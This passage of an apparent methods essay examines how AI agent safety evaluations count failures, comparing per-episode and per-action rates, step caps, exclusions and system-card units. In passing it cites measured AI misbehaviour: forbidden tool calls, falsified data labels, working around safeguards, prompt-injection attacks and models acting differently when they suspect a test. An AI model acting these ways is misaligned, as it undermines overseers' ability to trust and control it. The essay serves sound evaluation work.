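The argument for keeping the episode is that the agent did fail 45 times, and a user would have had to deal with every failure. Rare episodes may also cause most of the harm. Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A tester who routinely dropped outliers could therefore miss most of the harm the test is meant to find.

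Excluding an episode makes sense when its record is wrong. If a software fault logged one forbidden command 45 times, the agent failed only once, and the tester should correct the log or exclude the episode.

Some faults are less obvious. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. For one model, about 30% of the logs had roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The model usually entered these refusals in the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Refusing didn't end an attempt, which stopped only when the model submitted the right answer, filled its context or used 2.5 million tokens.

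The refusal logs contain very little activity that could have been unsafe. If the model's other attempts averaged 300 messages, the refusal logs would make up just over half of all messages, and including them would cut a per-message failure rate by more than half. A report can reasonably leave them out of that rate if it gives the number excluded. But refusing is a safe response to a request to hack something, so they should probably still count in the per-episode rate.

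It is harder to decide whether to exclude episodes with wrong instructions or impossible tasks, because deployed agents also encounter these problems. All seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents took place in misconfigured exercises, so a rule against misconfigured runs would have excluded them all. It is better to report results for sound and broken tasks separately.

Testers can check an exclusion by asking whether they would have made it if the episode had been clean. A clean long episode would have lowered the per-action rate from 0.25% to 0.13%, so a developer would have had little reason to look for a fault in it. Testers can avoid this bias by writing the exclusion rule before they see the failures and applying it to every episode.

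Limiting an episode's weight keeps it in the data but stops it from dominating the result. The tester sets a maximum number of actions, counts any longer episode as having that many, and scales down its failures in proportion. With a maximum of 200, the long episode in the example counts as 200 actions and 4.5 failures.

| Most actions counted from one episode | Failure rate | Effective number of episodes |
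|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.35% | 87 |
| 200 | 0.44% | 60 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 21 |
| No maximum | 1.26% | 3.9 |

A maximum of 20 gives every episode the same weight, so the result is the average episode rate, while having no maximum gives the per-action rate. Maximums in between produce figures that are useful for following one agent from month to month, because a single episode can't move them much. But these figures don't predict the total number of failures or the agent's behavior in a typical episode, and a tester could pick the maximum that gives the most flattering result.

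Reporting short and long episodes separately avoids the compromise. The agent failed on 0.25% of its actions in the short episodes and 2.25% in the long one, and readers can combine these rates to match their own mix of short and long jobs. If one job in 1,000 is long, the expected per-action rate is 0.43%, and if one in 20 is long, it is 1.9%. The drawback is that the 2.25% comes from a single episode, so the tester has to state how many episodes each rate is based on. The tester should also set the boundary between short and long before looking at the failures.

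### What a step cap leaves out

A step cap cuts extremely long episodes short, which also removes any failures that would have come after the cap. Suppose, as before, that the long episode's first failure comes at action 400 and the other 44 follow at even intervals. The short episodes never reach any of the caps below.

| Step cap | Failures recorded | Per-episode rate | Per-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
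| 100 actions | 5 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 500 actions | 8 | 6% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 actions | 22 | 6% | 0.74% |
| None | 50 | 6% | 1.26% |

With a cap of 100, the long episode looks like a clean episode of 100 actions. The agent is the same in all four rows, so two agents with different caps can have different failure rates even if they behave identically.

The same rule can cap episodes at different lengths for different models. The UK AI Security Institute stopped attempts when a model's context window was full, which happens sooner for a model with a smaller window. Its limit of 2.5 million tokens also allows fewer actions for a model that writes more at each step.

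To compare agents with different caps, the tester can cut both sets of logs at the lower cap. Suppose Agent C has a cap of 100 actions and fails in 6 of 100 episodes, while Agent D has a cap of 1,000 and fails in 15 of 100 on the same tasks. If only five of D's episodes failed within the first 100 actions, the fair comparison is 6% for C and 5% for D.

A report needs to give the number of episodes that the cap cut off, because the logs can't show how Agent C would have behaved after action 100. If 30 of its clean episodes reached the cap, its rate without a cap could be anywhere from 6% to 36%. Only another test with a higher cap can narrow that range.

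Runs with the same number of actions can have different numbers of opportunities to fail. Shao and colleagues therefore add checkpoints to their tasks to record whether each run reached the situation the task is meant to test. In their memory experiment, when the older model received no useful hint, it found the information it would later need in only 65.5% of runs. The other runs provide no evidence about its memory.

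If an agent finds a password in 65.5% of runs and misuses it in 20% of all runs, it misuses the password in 31% of the runs where it finds it. A low cap on run length widens this gap because more runs end before the agent finds the password. Shao and colleagues report results for all runs together with results for the runs that reached the relevant point. A safety report could do the same, because the 20% describes the risk of the whole task and the 31% describes the agent's behavior once it has the password.

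### What do published evaluations report?

Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. In 31 of the 51 entries (they split one repository in two), the software drops such runs without a visible count. In 11 it folds them into the score, and in nine it logs them elsewhere.

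The audit doesn't show how long the dropped runs were, but unsuccessful runs are often long. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed published records from MAESTRO, a study of multi-agent systems. The median failed run had 48 logged operations and 78,523 tokens, compared with 10 and 11,586 for the median successful run. In records of theorem-proving attempts, all 44 one-step attempts succeeded, but only 74 of the 864 longer ones did. Harder problems could explain these associations, but software that drops failed runs may still remove many of the longest episodes.

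A reanalysis of GAP, a safety benchmark for agents, shows that the number of failures can depend heavily on whether testers count forbidden tool calls or only unsafe answers. The agent's written answer was safe in 4,855 samples, but 1,002 of those (20.6%) also contained a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those 1,002, the agent refused the request in its answer. A tester who graded only the answers would have counted all 1,002 as safe.

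Masters and colleagues also scored fixed sets of outputs under different published rules. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a science test, moved by no more than one percentage point. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the choice of grader changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning skills, the same submissions scored 34.2% when an above-median result counted as a pass and 13.3% when only a gold medal did.

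These comparisons measure task success, mostly with old models, and Masters and colleagues could use only collections with detailed records. The gaps may therefore differ in size for safety rates. But a grader of agent logs makes similar choices when counting failures. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the run records with a *drops manifest*, a list of what each score used, filtered out or combined.

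Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, two of which concern safety. *Compliance* is the share of tasks without a violation. *Harm* is 1 minus the average of the worst-violation scores described earlier, counting only tasks with a violation. Neither measure depends on how many actions an agent took.

Another of their measures, *resource consistency*, does respond to length. It compares the cost, time or number of calls across repeated runs of the same task. If calls were the only resource counted, a task with four runs of 20 calls and one of 2,000 would score about 0.15, compared with 1 for five equal runs. The low score would alert a reader to an unusual run, but it wouldn't show whether the failures happened in that run.

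Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a combined risk by multiplying the share of violating tasks by their average severity. Suppose that, in the 100-episode example, the five short failing episodes contain only low-grade violations (0.25) and the long one contains a high-grade violation (1). The average severity is 0.375, and the risk is 0.06 × 0.375, or 0.0225. An agent with one low-grade violation in each of nine episodes and none in the others has the same risk (0.09 × 0.25). Rabanser and colleagues publish the share and severity as well as their product, so readers can tell such agents apart.

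The UK AI Security Institute's transcript analysis reports that the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. It also plots the length of every log, which a pass rate leaves out. Most logs had 100 to 800 messages, and the shorter ones tended to be successes. The institute found the repeated refusals after noticing a cluster of logs near 800 messages.

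The pass rate alone would have made the refusing model look incapable of tasks it had never tried. Counting messages costs almost nothing, and using another language model to search 90 failed logs for one feature cost about £30. The institute recommends publishing the results of such checks with the scores.

### Which units do system cards use?

The safety rates that companies publish in system cards use different units, even within one card. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model write a new final turn. A monitor rated the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

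The card describes this result both as 53% fewer flags and as 53% fewer "actions," but the denominator is tasks. The monitor graded each turn as a whole, so a turn with 45 serious violations would apparently count the same as a turn with one. The figure is therefore similar to a per-episode rate, but it covers only the last turn. The method is also less likely to reveal problems that build up over a model's own long work, because other models produced much of the earlier conversation.

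If the tasks are independent, the difference between 34 and 73 flags is too large to be chance. A rough 95% interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 69%. But several flags may come from the same project. If one project had produced 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's flags and none of GPT-6 Astra's, removing it would shrink the reduction from 53% to 36%.

Other tests in the card, and the cards for two Anthropic models, use different units:

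| Model | What was measured | Published figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious misaligned behavior in simulated coding work | 0.063% | Final turn of a task |
| GPT-6 Astra | Falsified data labels, in a test by Apollo Research | 0.17% | Run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks through planted instructions, in a test by Gray Swan | 8.5% | Scenario, with up to 15 attempts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Working around safeguards and similar behavior in internal use | Under 0.01% | Completion |
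| Mythos 5.2 | Letting the belief that it is in a test affect a choice | 43% | Audit transcript |

The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A completion is usually one model response, and an agent produces one on every pass through its loop. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were independent, at least one case would occur in 1% of episodes with 100 completions and in 18% of episodes with 2,000.

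The 0.01% rate for Mythos 5.1 is per completion, while OpenAI's 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra is per turn. If the units are ignored, Mythos 5.1 would appear to misbehave about a sixth as often as GPT-6 Astra. But if a turn has 20 completions, 0.01% per completion is about 0.2% per turn, or three times OpenAI's figure. The two companies also counted different behavior, so neither comparison ranks the models.

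The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, so a transcript counts once however often the behavior occurs in it. This awareness isn't itself a safety failure, but it affects how far readers can trust the other results. Even with a stated unit, confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the behavior was, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

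### A disclosure list

A reader needs eight things to detect a dominant episode and work out its effect:

1. Definitions of an episode, an action and a failure. These show whether 45 repeats of one mistake count as 45 failures or as one.
2. The per-episode and per-action rates, with the counts behind them.
3. The distribution of episode lengths, including the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum. Readers can then judge whether the test resembles their own work.
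4. The share of all actions and of all failures in the longest 1% of episodes.
5. Both rates with and without the most influential episode.
6. Confidence intervals that treat the episode, or a larger group such as the task, as the unit.
7. The step cap, the number of episodes that reached it, and the number of exclusions with the reason for each.
8. The severity of the failures, kept apart from their frequency.

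The choice of interval can change a conclusion, as Pan and colleagues found with self-driving test cars. Waymo's cars dropped out of self-driving mode about 2.1% less often per mile each month. Under a model that treats the events as independent, the standard error was 1.1 percentage points, so the decline looked like weak evidence of improvement. But the events varied about twice as much as that model allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

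The table below applies the list to the 100-episode example. It also assumes that the tester set a cap of 5,000 actions, excluded nothing, and judged three failures in the long episode to be serious.

| Item | Entry for the 100-episode example |
|---|---|
| Episode | One attempt at one task, from start to stop |
| Action | One tool call |
| Failure | A tool call outside the agent's permissions, with repeats counted separately |
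| Per-episode rate | 6% (6 of 100), 95% interval 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Per-action rate | 1.26% (50 of 3,980), 95% interval 0.10% to 1.80% from resampling episodes; unreliable because one episode dominates |
| Episode length | Median 20 actions, 99th percentile 20, maximum 2,000 |
| Longest 1% of episodes | 50% of actions and 90% of failures |
| Without the most influential episode | 5.05% per episode and 0.25% per action |
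| Step cap | 5,000 actions, reached by no episode |
| Exclusions | None (100 episodes started and 100 counted) |
| Severity | 47 minor failures in six episodes and 3 serious ones in one episode |

A company that plans to use the agent only for short jobs can rely mainly on the rates without the long episode. If it plans to use the agent for long jobs, it can see that the test included only one long job, which went badly.

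Most of these entries take little work once the logs exist. The per-action rate takes more, because the grader has to keep reading after the first failure. A tester who can't do this extra grading can still publish the per-episode rate, the episode lengths, the cap and the exclusions.

It would be even more useful to publish a file with one line per episode, giving its task, length, number of minor and serious failures, and reason for stopping. Readers could then recalculate the rates and try other ways of weighting the episodes. The file would contain no text from the episodes, so it could be published even when the full logs are private. Pan and colleagues add that an incident rate should refer to a particular version of the measurement method, since a different judge or set of tasks can change the result.

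### Does a report need one headline number?

Many readers will see only one number, and a report has good reasons to give them one. Readers easily ignore a long table, and a buyer eventually has to choose one agent. If the report publishes several rates, a developer can advertise the most flattering one.

But a developer can also choose the most flattering rate in private, and readers would not know. In the example, the rates range from 0.27% for the average episode rate to 6% for the per-episode rate, a 22-fold difference. Developers can best prevent this by choosing the headline measure before the test and publishing the table with it.

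The measure should fit the decision. This is usually the per-episode rate for assigning a task and the expected number of failures for planning cleanup. The headline should include the unit and any episode that dominates the result, which takes only one sentence: "Six of 100 tasks contained an unsafe action, and one task accounted for 45 of the 50 unsafe actions."

OpenAI's headline result is that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result mostly meets this standard because both models continued the same tasks and the card gives the counts. Adding that each flag refers to one final turn would keep readers from mistaking the result for a rate per action.

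No average is enough when a single failure could be catastrophic, so Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. An operator could similarly require that no test episode contain a serious failure, whatever the headline rate. The agent in the example would fail that requirement because of its one long episode.
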